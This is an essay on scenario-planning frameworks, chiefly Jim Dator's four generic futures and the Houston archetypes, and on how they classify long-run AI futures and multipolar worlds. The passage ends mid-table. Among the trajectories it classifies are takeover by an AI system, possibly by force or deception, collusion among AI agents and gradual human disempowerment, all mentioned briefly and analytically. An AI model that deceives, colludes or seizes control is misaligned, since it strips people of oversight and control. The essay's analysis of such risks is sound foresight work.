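# Scenario frameworks for the long-run future of AI and how they treat multipolar worlds

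## What a scenario framework is and which AI futures it should cover

A scenario describes one possible future so that people can prepare for it. A scenario framework is a rule for producing a set of scenarios, or for sorting existing ones into a few types. Scenario planning began in the military and spread to business, mainly through the oil company Shell, and then to governments. Researchers now apply it to the long-run future of artificial intelligence (AI), where the possibilities under debate range from AI progress stalling to AI ending human control over events.

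A planning team that works with four types of future will prepare for those four and can easily overlook a possibility that fits none of them. It therefore matters which futures each framework can describe. Multipolar worlds, in which several powers persist and none can dominate the rest, are hard to place. Much writing on advanced AI is about who wins, and much general futures work is about whether society grows or collapses, so neither has an obvious category for a world with no winner and no collapse.

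### Scenarios and forecasts

The word "scenario" comes from theatre and cinema. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, adopted it after Hollywood had replaced it with "screenplay". According to *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018), he reportedly liked the word because it emphasised storytelling more than forecasting. Definitions later multiplied, and so did complaints about the lack of an agreed one.

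Spaniol and Rowland checked whether the complaints were fair. They searched a library of scholarly work going back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 405 passages, kept the 77 that defined the term, and counted the words. "Future" appears in 53 of the 77. Of the 378 uses of the most frequent terms, 45% concern the future and the outside world, 34% concern the qualities of a good scenario (it should be possible, consistent and told as a story), and 21% concern its place in a set of alternatives. Combining these, a scenario is a plausible story about future conditions that its users do not control, and is one of a set of meaningfully different stories. Counting words is a crude method, and the library leaned towards the school of planning that grew up around Shell, so the result may reflect that school's habits more than scenarios in general, but it is adequate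 as a working definition.

*The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) distinguishes scenarios that describe an end state, the condition of the world at some date, from those that describe the chain of events leading there. Many scenarios do both. The distinction matters for AI because one country could come to dominate through a sudden technical lead or through thirty years of slow economic advantage, and a framework that sorts scenarios by end state would group these two histories together.

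A forecast, by contrast, makes a claim about what will happen or how likely it is. Most forecasting models project past trends forward, according to *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science). Analysts can vary the assumptions to get high, medium and low cases, but all three assume that the system will keep working the same way, and that assumption becomes less reliable the further ahead they look. Scenarios are not meant to be accurate predictions, but they allow the system itself to change. GO-Science says that no single scenario will come true, though parts of several probably will.

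Work on AI separates scenarios from forecasts less clearly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can), treats scenarios as a kind of forecasting, and some of its main examples include dates. The review also describes a dispute about detailed scenarios. Supporters say that spelling out the milestones forces critics to identify which step they find implausible. Sceptics reply that a series of steps can be implausible as a whole even if each step is plausible.

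Arithmetic supports the sceptics, because the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities at each branch. A story with ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has only about a 35% chance of happening as described (0.9 to the tenth power). This is a reason not to read a scenario as a forecast, but a much weaker reason not to use one to prepare. It is also a reason to sort futures into types, since a type includes every story that shares its main features, and its probability is the sum of theirs.

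### How planners get a set

Scenarios are by far the most used method in the field. Hines (2025), in *Methodologies in Futures Studies and Foresight*, compared catalogues of methods from 1978, 1997 and 2009, found six methods common to all three, and judged that most futurists today still use only one of them, scenarios.

Scenarios nearly always come in sets. *Using scenarios for policy and strategy*, a short guide from the School of International Futures (SOIF), puts the usual number at three to five, because more would overload people and fewer would lead them to choose between the scenarios instead of exploring them all. The guide also gives three tests for a set. The scenarios should differ in how their worlds work, each should be internally consistent, and the set as a whole should inform a decision that somebody actually faces.

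None of these tests measures coverage. A set of scenarios can be distinct, coherent and useful to the client and still miss a future that specialists take seriously. Such a gap may not matter much for a firm thinking about recruitment, one of SOIF's own examples. It is more worrying with AI, because some of the possible mistakes are permanent.

GO-Science describes three ways of building a set of scenarios. Planners can start from a few given archetypes and fill them in for their own subject. They can cross the two most important uncertainties in a grid, which yields four scenarios. Or they can list many factors, give each a few possible values and keep the consistent combinations, a procedure futurists call morphological analysis.

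An archetype is a general type of future, such as growth or collapse, that covers many specific scenarios. *Mapping archetype scenarios across the three horizons* (2024) describes archetypes as common patterns or shapes of change that help to explain how a subject typically develops. In *Discovering Six Novel Scenario Archetypes in Science Fiction Films*, Fergnani and Song (2020) call an archetype that a facilitator gives participants in advance a predetermined image of the future. The futurist Jim Dator's four generic futures, the best-known set of archetypes, are used this way.

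In such an exercise, as Bishop and colleagues describe it, small groups of participants each read a paragraph about a rather extreme future, such as a green one or one dominated by multinational companies. Each group then works out what its future would mean for law, politics, family life, work and other areas. In one variant, the other groups have to guess the original paragraph from these consequences. Participants can start without first struggling with the uncertainty of the future, but whoever wrote the paragraphs has already decided which futures they will consider. Participants who build a grid or a table of factors make that decision themselves, although they too make it early, when they choose the axes.

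Scenario sets also have competitors. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, sorts the tools for exploring AI futures into nine kinds and weighs each:

| Tool | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Free imagination | Pull towards extremes; little realism |
| Books from a single discipline | Depth of fact and argument | Poor predictions; disagreements that paralyse |
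| Surveys | A snapshot of current beliefs | Questions are easy to misunderstand; poor predictions |
| Interdisciplinary studies | A rounded view | Groupthink; hard to set the scope |
| Evidence synthesis | A broad base in research | Slow; the evidence changes quickly |
| Extrapolation from data | Measurements few people dispute | Trends bend and break |
| Participatory workshops | Legitimacy with the public | Costly; hard to get commitment |
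| Video games and other interactive fiction | The audience tries out alternatives | The weaknesses of fiction, plus limits of budget |
| Role-play | Stakeholders explore together | Depends on who is in the room |

Avin thought there was too much fiction about AI and too little role-play, and he knew of no participatory workshops on long-term AI. Most of the literature he cites dates from 2018 or earlier, so his count is old. His general complaint has aged better. Using the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "half pipe of doom", he argues that attention swings between utopia and catastrophe and neglects the futures in between. He proposes looking at the full range of stories about AI and asking which dominate without good reason and which are rarely told. One can ask the same about the categories people use to sort these stories.

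### Nine trajectories

We can judge a framework's coverage against the nine trajectories below, all of which come up in the debate about AI safety. Some of them depend on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* records a usage in which a slow takeoff means continuous progress that outsiders can observe, even if it is very rapid by ordinary standards, and a fast takeoff means jumps in capability that happen too quickly for outsiders to follow.

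1. A plateau in capability. AI becomes very useful and then stops improving. *60+ Possible Futures*, a forum post that collects short sketches, has an entry in which self-improvement levels off at an IQ of about 180, and others in which AGI proves too difficult or too expensive to build.

2. Slow diffusion under existing institutions. *60+ Possible Futures* includes a version in which AGI develops over decades or centuries, and people have time to adapt and to correct its values as they go.

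3. A negotiated halt. The world coordinates to shut down dangerous AI development. This is the favoured strategy in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

4. A fast takeoff that leaves one human-led power dominant. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a project in which the US government becomes heavily involved in AI development and the United States ends up dominating the globe.

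5. Takeover by an AI system. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents an attempted takeover as the expected result of building very powerful AI by current methods.

6. A power grab by a few people using AI. A dictator could build an army and a police force of machines designed for total loyalty, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes less dramatic routes to the same concentration: firms whose advantages in data and computing power reinforce themselves, and states that extend surveillance and automate government.

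7. Lasting competition among several AI-equipped powers. In one of the scenarios in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, nations hold AI at safe levels by threatening to interfere with one another's projects. *60+ Possible Futures* has a friendlier version, in which humans and machines trade and respect property rights, and no single agent is stronger than all the others combined.

8. Gradual loss of human influence, without any takeover. Writers on AI safety call this gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the idea, accepts that events could follow such a course for a long time but doubts that it would run smoothly to the end.

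9. War or collapse. *60+ Possible Futures* has humanity destroying itself before AGI arrives, through nuclear war or an engineered pandemic among other causes.

The evidence behind these entries is uneven. *60+ Possible Futures* is a brainstorm that offered to add any new scenario its author thought had at least a 0.01% chance of happening. It shows that people discuss a plateau and slow diffusion, but not how likely either is. The works on takeover and on concentrated power, by contrast, propose mechanisms that a reader can examine and reject.

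This nine-part list is meant for comparing frameworks, and other divisions are possible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses four trajectories. *60+ Possible Futures* uses eight groups and divides them first by whether anyone builds AGI at all, a question the nine-part list barely covers. Some of the categories are hard to separate. A national project could end with one person in charge of the nation, and would then count as a power grab. Slow diffusion and gradual disempowerment might be optimistic and pessimistic descriptions of the same thirty years. The list also mixes paths, such as a takeoff, with end states, such as a balance of power.

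The nine trajectories are also not mutually exclusive, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. *Why do we need social singularity?* allows for several trajectories unfolding in parallel, and for a long, gradual decline interrupted by a sudden revolution. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* discusses how the world might move from one of its scenarios to another, and a halt can follow from any of the others. A framework covers a trajectory if a reader can place the trajectory somewhere in it without stretching the definitions.

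### Four questions inside the word "multipolar"

Lasting competition among several powers is what many people mean by a multipolar world, but writers on AI use the word for other things too. It runs together at least four questions:

1. How many actors build advanced AI?
2. How many hold political and military power?
3. How many AI systems act independently of one another?
4. Does the arrangement last?

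Suppose that one company builds all the advanced AI in the world and licenses it to five rival states, each of which commands thousands of AI agents. This world can correctly be described as having a single centre of power, because it has one AI builder, or as multipolar, because it has five military powers. The number of independent AI systems is harder to give. It might be five if each state tightly controls its agents, thousands if it does not, or in effect one if copies of the same model cooperate across borders. The arrangement also lasts only as long as the company keeps licensing its AI to all five states.

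The same slippage occurs in the literature. *The Economics of p(doom)* defines a multipolar scenario as one in which developers build several transformative AI systems at about the same time. This definition concerns the first and third questions. The paper then gives a reason for doubt on the fourth. Small differences between the systems would compound, because a more capable system can use more computing power and improve itself faster, so one may eventually dominate the others.

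How quickly this happens depends on what counts as dominating. If four systems start equally capable and one improves by 50% a year while the other three improve by 40%, the leader is twice as capable as any single rival after about ten years, but it needs about sixteen to match the three combined. These figures are only an illustration, and they leave out the possibility that the laggards copy the leader, which could keep the gap from opening. Still, they suggest that whether a multipolar arrangement lasts depends heavily on whether the weaker parties can act together, and not on growth rates alone.

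*The Economics of p(doom)* argues in a footnote that even if competing AI systems stayed in balance for a long time, humans would fare badly, both in their power to make decisions and in their access to resources. A balance among AI systems therefore doesn't guarantee a balance among people, and a framework that puts all worlds with several powers in one category will hide the difference. The Threat of Sabotage scenario in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concerns a balance among people, since its powers are nations. The paper gives the scenario little space because it does not seem to be stable enough or to reduce risk enough.

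A singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making agency at the highest level of world order, is one possible answer to the second question in the list. Bostrom also uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, and the possibility of such a lead is a reason the answer to the fourth question might be no. "Dispersed" is a wider term than "multipolar" and describes power spread over many holders, including firms, communities and individuals as well as states. A world of three great powers can be multipolar without power being dispersed, because most people in it may have no say in decisions.

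### A test world

In one hypothetical future, around 2060, three blocs of states hold most of the military power, and none could subdue the other two. Every bloc depends on several firms that own much of the computing infrastructure, but no firm could govern or replace a bloc. A great many AI agents, working for governments, firms or private people, run businesses, manage public services and negotiate with one another, and no group of them could take control. Output grows much faster than it did in the early twenty-first century. A treaty between the blocs limits some kinds of AI system but not others.

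This world is invented, and readers need not think it likely. It is useful because it combines features that frameworks tend to keep apart, such as fast growth, a legal limit on technology and a balance of power. Classifying it under each framework in turn shows which feature of a future that framework emphasizes most. Three of the four questions have fairly clear answers here: several actors build advanced AI, several hold power, and a great many AI systems act independently. The fourth has no clear answer because the description covers only an end state, leaving open how the world got there and whether the balance will hold in 2070.

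## Dator's four generic futures

Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, at first believed that there was one true future and that he could predict it with good data and models. In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, Dator (2009) recalls that he changed his mind because he kept encountering confident statements about the future that contradicted one another, yet each made sense if he accepted its premises and data. Some writers expected new technology to bring a prosperous post-industrial age. Others expected overpopulation, pollution and resource depletion to ruin society, and a few foresaw a fully automated world without work. He concluded that accurate prediction was possible only for narrow subjects over short periods, and that researchers should study people's images of the future instead.

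He therefore collected as many images as he could. He read the long-range plans of companies and public bodies, speeches by politicians, and laws and regulations for the future they implied. He read books about the future and the closing chapters of books on other subjects, where authors often speculate about what comes next. He added science fiction, opinion polls, and the views of his students and of audiences around the world. After considering many ways to organise this material, he sorted it into four piles: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation.

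Continued growth is the official view of modern governments, schools and organisations. Dator sees their purpose as building an economy and keeping it growing forever. This is by far the most common image of the future, because nearly all official statements about the future assume it. In a stagnating economy, the same image appears as renewed growth.

In a collapse, society falls to a lower level of development or humanity dies out. The cause may be economic, environmental or moral, or external, such as an invasion or a meteor. Dator insists that collapse is not a worst case, because some people would welcome a simpler life and many already earn a good living from other people's disasters. For most of his career, clients did not want to discuss collapse, and many futurists with similar sets of scenarios left it out. The financial crisis of 2008 made it a respectable topic.

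Discipline appeals to people who think endless growth is undesirable or impossible. They want society to focus on survival and fair distribution, or to organise life around deeper religious, political or cultural values. Dator's examples range from Christian charity to Juche, the state ideology of North Korea.

Transformation is the future in which technology changes life, including human life, into a new "posthuman" form. Dator names robotics and artificial intelligence first among the technologies responsible, followed by genetic engineering, nanotechnology and space settlement. *A Methodological Interlude*, from the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a Californian research organisation, quotes a broader definition he gave in 1998. Under that definition, a transformational society could be "high tech" or "high spirit", so long as it brought new forms of belief and organisation and did not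 return to older ones. The last condition separates transformation from discipline, which usually looks back to values that people consider ancient or natural.

### Whether the four cover everything, and whether they are equally likely

Dator claims that his four piles are complete. In 1998 he wrote that every image of the future he had met, in every culture, fitted one of them, although he admitted that sorting "does violence" to the richness of the material. In 2009 he allowed that some images seemed to overlap two piles. He also set aside two kinds of image: the expectation of no change, once normal in slow-moving societies, and the belief that the future is in God's hands.

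The essay gives no counts or list of the images and does not mention anyone else repeating the sorting. Critics have complained that nobody ever tested the four categories rigorously. The sorting may also have worked largely because of how the categories are defined. Whatever one measures about a society can go up, go down, stay within limits that people choose, or stop being a sensible thing to measure, and almost any future will fit one of these descriptions. *Jim Dator's Alternative Futures and the Path to IAF's Aspirational Futures* (Bezold, 2009) notes that popular and expert images changed over three decades while Dator's four categories stayed the same. This may be because he had found something permanent, or because the categories were broad enough to fit any new image.

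Dator also claims that all four futures are equally likely in the long run, and that planners should therefore consider them equally seriously. He does not derive these probabilities. In 1998 he had said only that he tried not to assume any of the four was the most likely, which is a much weaker claim. Declining to rank the futures is a sensible rule for running a workshop, but assigning each a 25% probability is a forecast that needs evidence.

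Equal probabilities are usually defended on the grounds that we have no reason to favour one possibility over another, but the probabilities then depend on how we divide the possibilities. Dator sometimes splits growth into two futures. If all five futures are then equally likely, growth rises from 25% to 40% and each of the others falls to 20%, although nobody has learned anything about the world. The original four also can't stay equally likely "in the long run", though they might be at some particular date, because extinction is irreversible. With a constant 1% chance of extinction per century, humanity would more likely than not be gone after about seventy centuries, and the probability of collapse would keep rising after that.

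One can defend taking all four futures equally seriously without claiming they are equally likely. Dator observes that most people begin by assuming that whatever is happening now will continue, so a planner who ranked futures by how likely they seemed would often prepare only for more of the present. This seems to me the better argument for the method, and it doesn't require numerical probabilities.

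### The workshop

Dator uses the four futures as the fourth stage of a seven-stage exercise, to loosen people's assumptions before they choose a future to work towards. A community first discusses its history, then its present problems, then the trends and new issues likely to affect it over the next 20 to 50 years. After experiencing the four futures, its members describe the future they would prefer, decide what to do now to move towards it, and set up a permanent unit to keep looking ahead.

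The organisers divide the participants into groups of no more than ten and place each group in one future. Ideally each future has its own room, with decorations, sounds, objects and actors. Otherwise the groups read a short description. No group sees the other futures beforehand. The instructions tell participants that they have no more control over being in this future than they had over when and where they were born, and that they should not argue about whether it is likely or pleasant. They then answer a series of questions together:

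- What do most people do in this world? Which of today's problems have gone, and which new ones have appeared?
- How probable is this future?
- How close is it to the future the group would prefer?
- What five things should people do now to bring about its desirable features, and what five to prevent the undesirable ones?

The groups work without facilitators, who in Dator's experience tend to take over, and a member of each group records the answers. At the debriefing, an organiser reads each future aloud before its group reports, so the others hear the description and the response together. If most groups found a way to live successfully in their future, the organiser then points this out. Dator takes this as support for his view that there are no best or worst cases.

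That lesson has a limit that matters for AI. A group can find ways to live in a depression or a poor farming community, but nobody can adapt to extinction, which Dator also counts as collapse. Only the workshop's last question, about prevention, applies to futures without survivors.

In August 2006, as part of a project on Hawaii's sustainability, organisers led more than 500 citizens, without preparation, into four rooms that simulated different futures for the islands in 2050. Each participant spent 45 minutes in each of two rooms. Five years later the Hawaii State Office of Planning (2011) used four futures set in 2060 to develop policies on climate change. The organisers of that exercise numbered the futures and withheld their themes, presumably so that a word like "collapse" would not influence people's opinions in advance.

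Dator also uses the template without a workshop, in what he calls deductive forecasting. The forecaster takes any institution, role or value and works out what it would be like in each of the four societies. His example is the family. To illustrate, families in a growing economy might pay others for more of their childcare and elder care, while after a collapse relatives might move in together to share food. A disciplined society might fix family roles according to its creed, and a transformed one might have to decide whether an artificial being can be a relative.

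Dator's method starts with a type of society and deduces what an institution would look like in it. This suits the family, which probably won't determine whether the world economy collapses, but it suits AI less well, since much of the debate is about whether AI will determine the state of society. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, use the history of atomic technology to argue that the effects of a new technology depend heavily on when and where it emerges. They recommend combining two sets of scenarios, one for how AI develops and one for the world it develops in. Dator's four societies provide only the second set.

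### Five futures for space

Dator wrote five short futures for a class at the International Space University in Strasbourg and asked students what each would mean for space exploration. Two of the five are growth futures. He allows extra variations when four futures cannot capture the main hopes and fears of the day, as long as each of the four types appears at least once.

In one growth future, the United States is the undisputed global hegemon. It has ended its multilateral agreements, trades only with countries that serve its current interests, and restricts individual rights at home. Europe, China with its neighbours, India and an Islamic Federation have closed ranks against the United States and one another. In the other growth future, huge regions largely controlled by transnational corporations have replaced nation-states. More people are well off than ever before, but there is also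 a gigantic underclass.

The collapse future is a long depression brought on by terrorism, the response to terrorism, and environmental change. The rich live in walled cities and travel between them by air. In the discipline future, the world has become a loose web of small, self-sufficient communities after a short dark age. They include religious, liberal, matriarchal, and patriarchal communities, and they trade only to stay on good terms. In the transformation future, artificially intelligent, genetically engineered beings do almost all the work. Humans are one intelligence among many, and the old political and economic systems survive only among a few groups who maintain them to remember the past.

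Power is dispersed or contested in at least four of these five futures. In the first growth future, a hegemon faces four hostile blocs, and in the second, regions are under corporate rule. Power is more dispersed in the discipline future than in either growth future, and even the collapse future has many separate enclaves. The transformation future is harder to classify because Dator does not say who makes decisions once the old systems have gone. With many kinds of intelligence and no government, power might be widely spread, or a single authority that Dator does not mention might control all the machines.

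Dator sorts futures by the direction in which society is changing, so futures in the same category can have different numbers of powers. His growth category includes both a world with one dominant state and a world with no states. Others who use the archetypes have also placed multipolar worlds in different categories. *Leveraging Strategic Foresight to Advance Worker Safety, Health, and Well-Being* (Streit, Felknor and colleagues, 2021) reviews two sets of scenarios about the future of work. In the Millennium Project's set, the continuation scenario is a multipolar world in which large corporations have more power than government. In the OECD's set, the scenario called "Multipolar" represents constraint, which is similar to Dator's discipline, and a scenario of cooperation between cities, businesses and governments represents transformation.

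Different authors can put similar arrangements of power in different categories. Dator places self-governing communities under discipline. In its guide to the technique, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) places decentralised, community-led government under transformation, because in its scenario this form of government accompanies rapid technological progress.

A planner who cares about the distribution of power could therefore treat it as a separate question. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) do this in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, which describes ten futures for the next thousand years to help astronomers look for signs of technology on other planets. They list rule by one, by few, by all and by none as possible values of a political factor, alongside economic and social factors. Whether a civilisation grows, stagnates or collapses is a separate question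 from who rules it.

### Where AI goes

AI enters Dator's scheme mainly through transformation, a category that covers very different outcomes. It includes a world where an AI system seizes control and remakes the planet, one where obedient machines provide everyone with abundance, and one where thousands of competing AI systems leave humans on the margins. Dator's space future fits the last two about equally well. In it, production is effortless and humans are one intelligence among many, but Dator doesn't specify whether humans can still overrule the others, which is what matters most to somebody worried about AI.

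Dator's reading list does not follow his definitions neatly. It places Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* under transformation, as expected, but it places Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, under collapse. It places an essay on progress by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", under growth. Dator apparently classified these works by where their authors thought technology was leading, and a user of the scheme can do the same with AI.

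*The Workflow as Medium* (2025), a paper on creative work with AI, explicitly connects AI to all four of Dator's futures. It links AI paternalism, in which systems make choices for people's own good, to a discipline future that is efficient and stable but leaves people little agency. Opaque systems lead to growth if they prove reliable and to a collapse of trust if they fail. Collusion among AI agents could lead to a transformed society that humans govern jointly with machines. However, the paper doesn't distinguish a future in which the colluding agents share power from one in which they take it.

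The University of Houston's version of the archetypes, which now dominates applied work, goes furthest in treating AI as one influence among several.

### The Houston variant

Dator's archetypes describe whole societies. The Houston group wanted patterns that would fit any subject, such as hotels or credit unions, which they call a domain. They treat the domain as a system, meaning the established way of doing things, and ask what happens to it. Hines, in *fun with scenario archetypes*, sets out the changes:

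| Dator | Houston | Meaning in the Houston version |
|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | Baseline | Present trends continue without major disturbance |
| Collapse | Collapse | The system becomes dysfunctional, for example through a lasting recession; no apocalypse is necessary |
| Discipline | New equilibrium | A challenge forces the system to compromise in order to save itself |
| Transformation | Transformation | A new system with new rules replaces the old one, whatever the cause |

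Hines's example of a new equilibrium is the 2008 bank bailouts, in which governments changed some rules to preserve the rest. Hines departs most from Dator here, because he thinks a society reorganised around new values, as in Dator's discipline, has undergone a transformation. In the Houston version, transformation need not involve technology, and three of the four archetypes keep at least the essence of the existing system.

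Hines explains elsewhere that a team writes the scenarios by identifying the main drivers of change and working out how each would turn out under each archetype. *Four Futures for Occupational Safety and Health* (Felknor, Streit and colleagues, 2023) documents in detail one such project at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The team collected more than 240 signs of change, condensed them into 119 statements, and drew eight drivers from these. Four groups then each drafted a scenario of 400 to 600 words for one archetype.

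Advanced technology, including AI, is a key driver in all four of the project's futures. In the baseline, it raises productivity faster than workers can retrain. In the collapse, robots take all the manual jobs, and distrust of AI leads some communities to live with little technology. In the new equilibrium, energy rules and skill shortages slow the adoption of technology. In the transformation, people's only jobs are social work, crafts and coordinating AI systems. The project shows that the archetypes can be used to distinguish between different outcomes of AI when the subject is narrow. Because its subject was American workplaces, it did not need to cover whether an AI system or a single state might end up in control.

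### A test on 78 scenario sets

The Houston group had noticed that it kept placing the archetypes in the same chronological order in its projects, and that clients found this order intuitive. Hines and five colleagues tested it in *Mapping archetype scenarios across the three horizons*. The Three Horizons framework divides change into the present system, a period of transition, and the next system. The team expected a domain to start in the baseline, pass through collapse or new equilibrium, and finish in transformation.

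Hines and colleagues looked for old scenario sets through web searches, five journals, online archives, their teaching collection, and Hines's consulting work, which supplied 21. They kept 78 of more than 100 sets, dropping any with a scenario that fitted the archetypes badly. A team member matched each scenario to an archetype, and one author reviewed all the entries for consistency. The analysts then judged how each domain had developed since its scenarios appeared. Only 25 of the sets had reached the end of the period they covered.

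| Where the domain had got to | All 78 sets | The 25 sets past their end date |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the baseline | 26 | 3 |
| Collapse | 22 | 7 |
| New equilibrium | 21 | 9 |
| Between collapse and new equilibrium | 2 | 1 |
| Transformation | 7 | 5 |

Of the seven domains that reached transformation, six passed through a transition first, and one, the demand for broadband, went there directly. Five of the six went through new equilibrium, one went through a mixture of new equilibrium and collapse, and none went through collapse alone. The team found this surprising because people often say that big changes require a crisis, but they acknowledge that the sample is too small to be conclusive.

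The study cannot show that the four archetypes cover all futures, because the team excluded sets that didn't fit. It is also not a very demanding test of the order. The technique assumes that every domain begins in the baseline, and the team used the archetypes to identify the later horizons, so a domain that reached transformation had reached the third horizon by definition. The expected order could fail mainly through a direct jump or a transformation that came too early, and with seven cases the team had few chances to observe either.

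The coding is also open to question. The team had no agreed criteria for deciding when a domain had moved from one archetype to another, and says other people's judgements would surely differ. On a count of the published list, 8 of the 25 completed sets come from the team's own past projects, and 4 of those reached transformation, compared with 1 of the other 17 (on the political future of South Africa). The difference may have an innocent explanation. For example, the team's clients may have worked in fast-moving industries, or analysts may notice more change in fields they know well. Independent coders could have helped to rule out bias in how the team coded its own projects.

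The sample includes one of Dator's own sets, four futures for Hawaii from 1999 to 2030. The team judged that Hawaii had moved from the baseline to collapse. The meaning of "collapse" has shifted considerably, and that judgment is easier to accept under the Houston definition, in which collapse can mean economic stagnation, than under Dator's.

### Slow transformation and fast takeoff

The team concludes that transformation rarely comes quickly. They cite the futurist Graham Molitor's model, in which public policy changes take 30 to 100 years, and describe the histories of electric light and the car as contests that lasted for decades. If the same held for AI, a fast takeoff would be very unlikely.

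The data give the conclusion only moderate support. All 25 completed sets covered periods of 10 to 16 years, and the team coded a fifth of the domains as reaching transformation within that time. The conclusion also depends on when one starts the clock. Critics of the original Three Horizons model had used Airbnb as an example of rapid disruption, but the team traces it back to couchsurfing in the late 1990s and describes a thirty-year journey "with a rapid take-off in the middle". They admit that including the earliest signs of a change makes it look longer. Someone who began the history of AI with the programs of the 1950s could likewise describe even an overnight takeoff as the end of a process that took more than seventy years.

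A deeper problem with applying the finding to AI is that higher education, hotels and state government change at the pace of the people and institutions in them. The argument for a fast takeoff is that AI systems could take over the work of improving AI, so that human pace would no longer set the limit. No domain in the sample worked this way, so the sample provides little evidence about whether such a process would be fast.

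It is more relevant to what happens after the capability exists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a group of economic sceptics who expect even very capable AI to take until the 2040s or later to transform the economy, because it takes time to build factories and robots, reorganise firms, and overcome regulation and public opposition. Decades of slow change in other fields somewhat support their view. But these delays apply to AI that people adopt voluntarily. A system that took control by force or deception would not have to wait for firms to reorganise, so the history of adoption is much less reassuring about a takeover.

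### The nine trajectories and the test world

The table places each of the nine trajectories from the previous section in Dator's original scheme.

| Trajectory | Place among Dator's four | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau in capability | Growth | Clear, but nothing marks it as a plateau |
| Slow diffusion under existing institutions | Growth | Clear |
| Negotiated halt | Discipline | Fair; growth if the rest of the economy carries on as before |
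| Fast takeoff, one human-led power dominant | Growth or transformation | Split |
| Takeover by an AI system | Transformation, or collapse if humans die out | Split |
| Power grab by a few people | Discipline, growth or transformation | Split; depends on what the rulers do |
| Lasting competition among AI-equipped powers | Any, most easily growth | Split |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Growth at first, transformation later | Split; no clear moment of change |
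| War or collapse | Collapse | Clear |

Each of the nine trajectories fits at least one of Dator's four futures, which partly supports his claim that they are complete. But five of the nine could fit more than one, and those five include nearly all the trajectories in which somebody or something gains or loses control. The Growth category also includes both a plateau and slow diffusion, which specialists treat separately. For example, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) explores plateaus in capability as a distinct pathway.

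Gradual disempowerment is the most awkward case for Dator's framework. For years it could look like continued growth, with rising output and familiar institutions, while AI systems made more and more of the decisions. A workshop group assigned the growth future would have no particular reason to ask who was making those decisions. The Houston version has the same weakness because its baseline is defined as a continuation of present trends, and the loss of human influence may be one of them.

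The test world, with its three blocs, many firms and great numbers of AI agents, is a growth future in Dator's scheme. Its output is rising fast, and it resembles his second space future, except that states still hold most of the military power. The AI treaty is some evidence for discipline, but it limits only some systems and nobody has reorganised society around it. The best case for transformation is that AI agents run businesses and public services, but the blocs and their governments are still in charge, whereas in Dator's transformed world such institutions have mostly disappeared.

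Under the Houston version, the test world's classification depends on the domain. For relations between states, it is a new equilibrium, because the blocs have accepted a treaty to preserve an order in which none can subdue the others. For the running of businesses and public services, it is a transformation. The balance of power alone does not determine the classification in either version. If a single world government replaced the three blocs and everything else stayed the same, the result would still count as growth under Dator's scheme.

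## Archetypes drawn from published scenarios and from films

Dator based his four futures on his own reading. Two other sets of archetypes are tied to more clearly defined collections of material. Environmental researchers proposed six global scenarios in the 1990s, and a British team later sorted more than 160 published scenarios into them. Two researchers in Singapore instead started with 140 science fiction films and derived six archetypes from them.

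Both exercises assume that many scenarios share storylines, assumptions and trends, so researchers can group them and compare the groups. *Exploring the usefulness of scenario archetypes in science-policy processes* (2019) states this assumption for biodiversity assessments. How well the method works for AI depends on which scenarios the comparison includes, and neither body of material was about AI.

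### The Global Scenario Group's six scenarios

The Tellus Institute and the Stockholm Environment Institute, which both research sustainability, set up the Global Scenario Group in 1995. Two years later the group proposed three types of world, which it called conventional worlds, great transitions and barbarization. According to *Scenario Archetypes* (Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues, 2012), the group then spent five years defining six scenarios, two for each type, and checking them for internal consistency.

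| World type | Scenario | What happens | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional worlds | Market forces | Free trade and deregulation drive growth, while inequality and pollution worsen | Markets and large firms; governments intervene little |
| Conventional worlds | Policy reform | Governments push hard for social and environmental goals, but consumers barely change their habits | States, within the present international order |
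| Great transitions | New sustainability paradigm | People adopt new values, consume less and come to see themselves as global citizens | Global institutions, to which states cede some sovereignty |
| Great transitions | Eco-communalism | Small, self-reliant communities live with high equality and low growth | Communities, through face-to-face democracy |
| Barbarization | Fortress world | Elites in protected enclaves control natural resources and an impoverished majority | Authoritarian elites |
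| Barbarization | Breakdown | Conflict spirals out of control, institutions disintegrate and industry declines | Tribal or feudal groups in many regions |

Unlike Dator's categories, these six differ visibly in who governs. The group quantified four of them using a model of the economy, society, resource use and the environment. It described eco-communalism and breakdown only in words, which affected how others later used the set.

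### Sorting the published scenarios

Hunt and colleagues belonged to Urban Futures, a project that tested whether today's sustainability measures at British regeneration sites would still work in 40 years. They needed scenarios to test against and wanted to know whether they could adopt an existing set instead of inventing another.

They found more than 450 scenarios published between 1997 and 2011 and sorted more than 160 of them. They started with a 2005 comparison in which Paul Raskin, the president of Tellus, matched the group's scenarios to those in five other studies. They added matches that other authors had proposed, then made more by reading each scenario's story and looking for similar features and values. The totals below count the entries in their published table. Some entries cover the same scenario in several studies, and some scenarios appear under two archetypes.

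| Archetype | Entries |
|---|---|
| Market forces | 32 |
| Policy reform | 29 |
| Fortress world | 24 |
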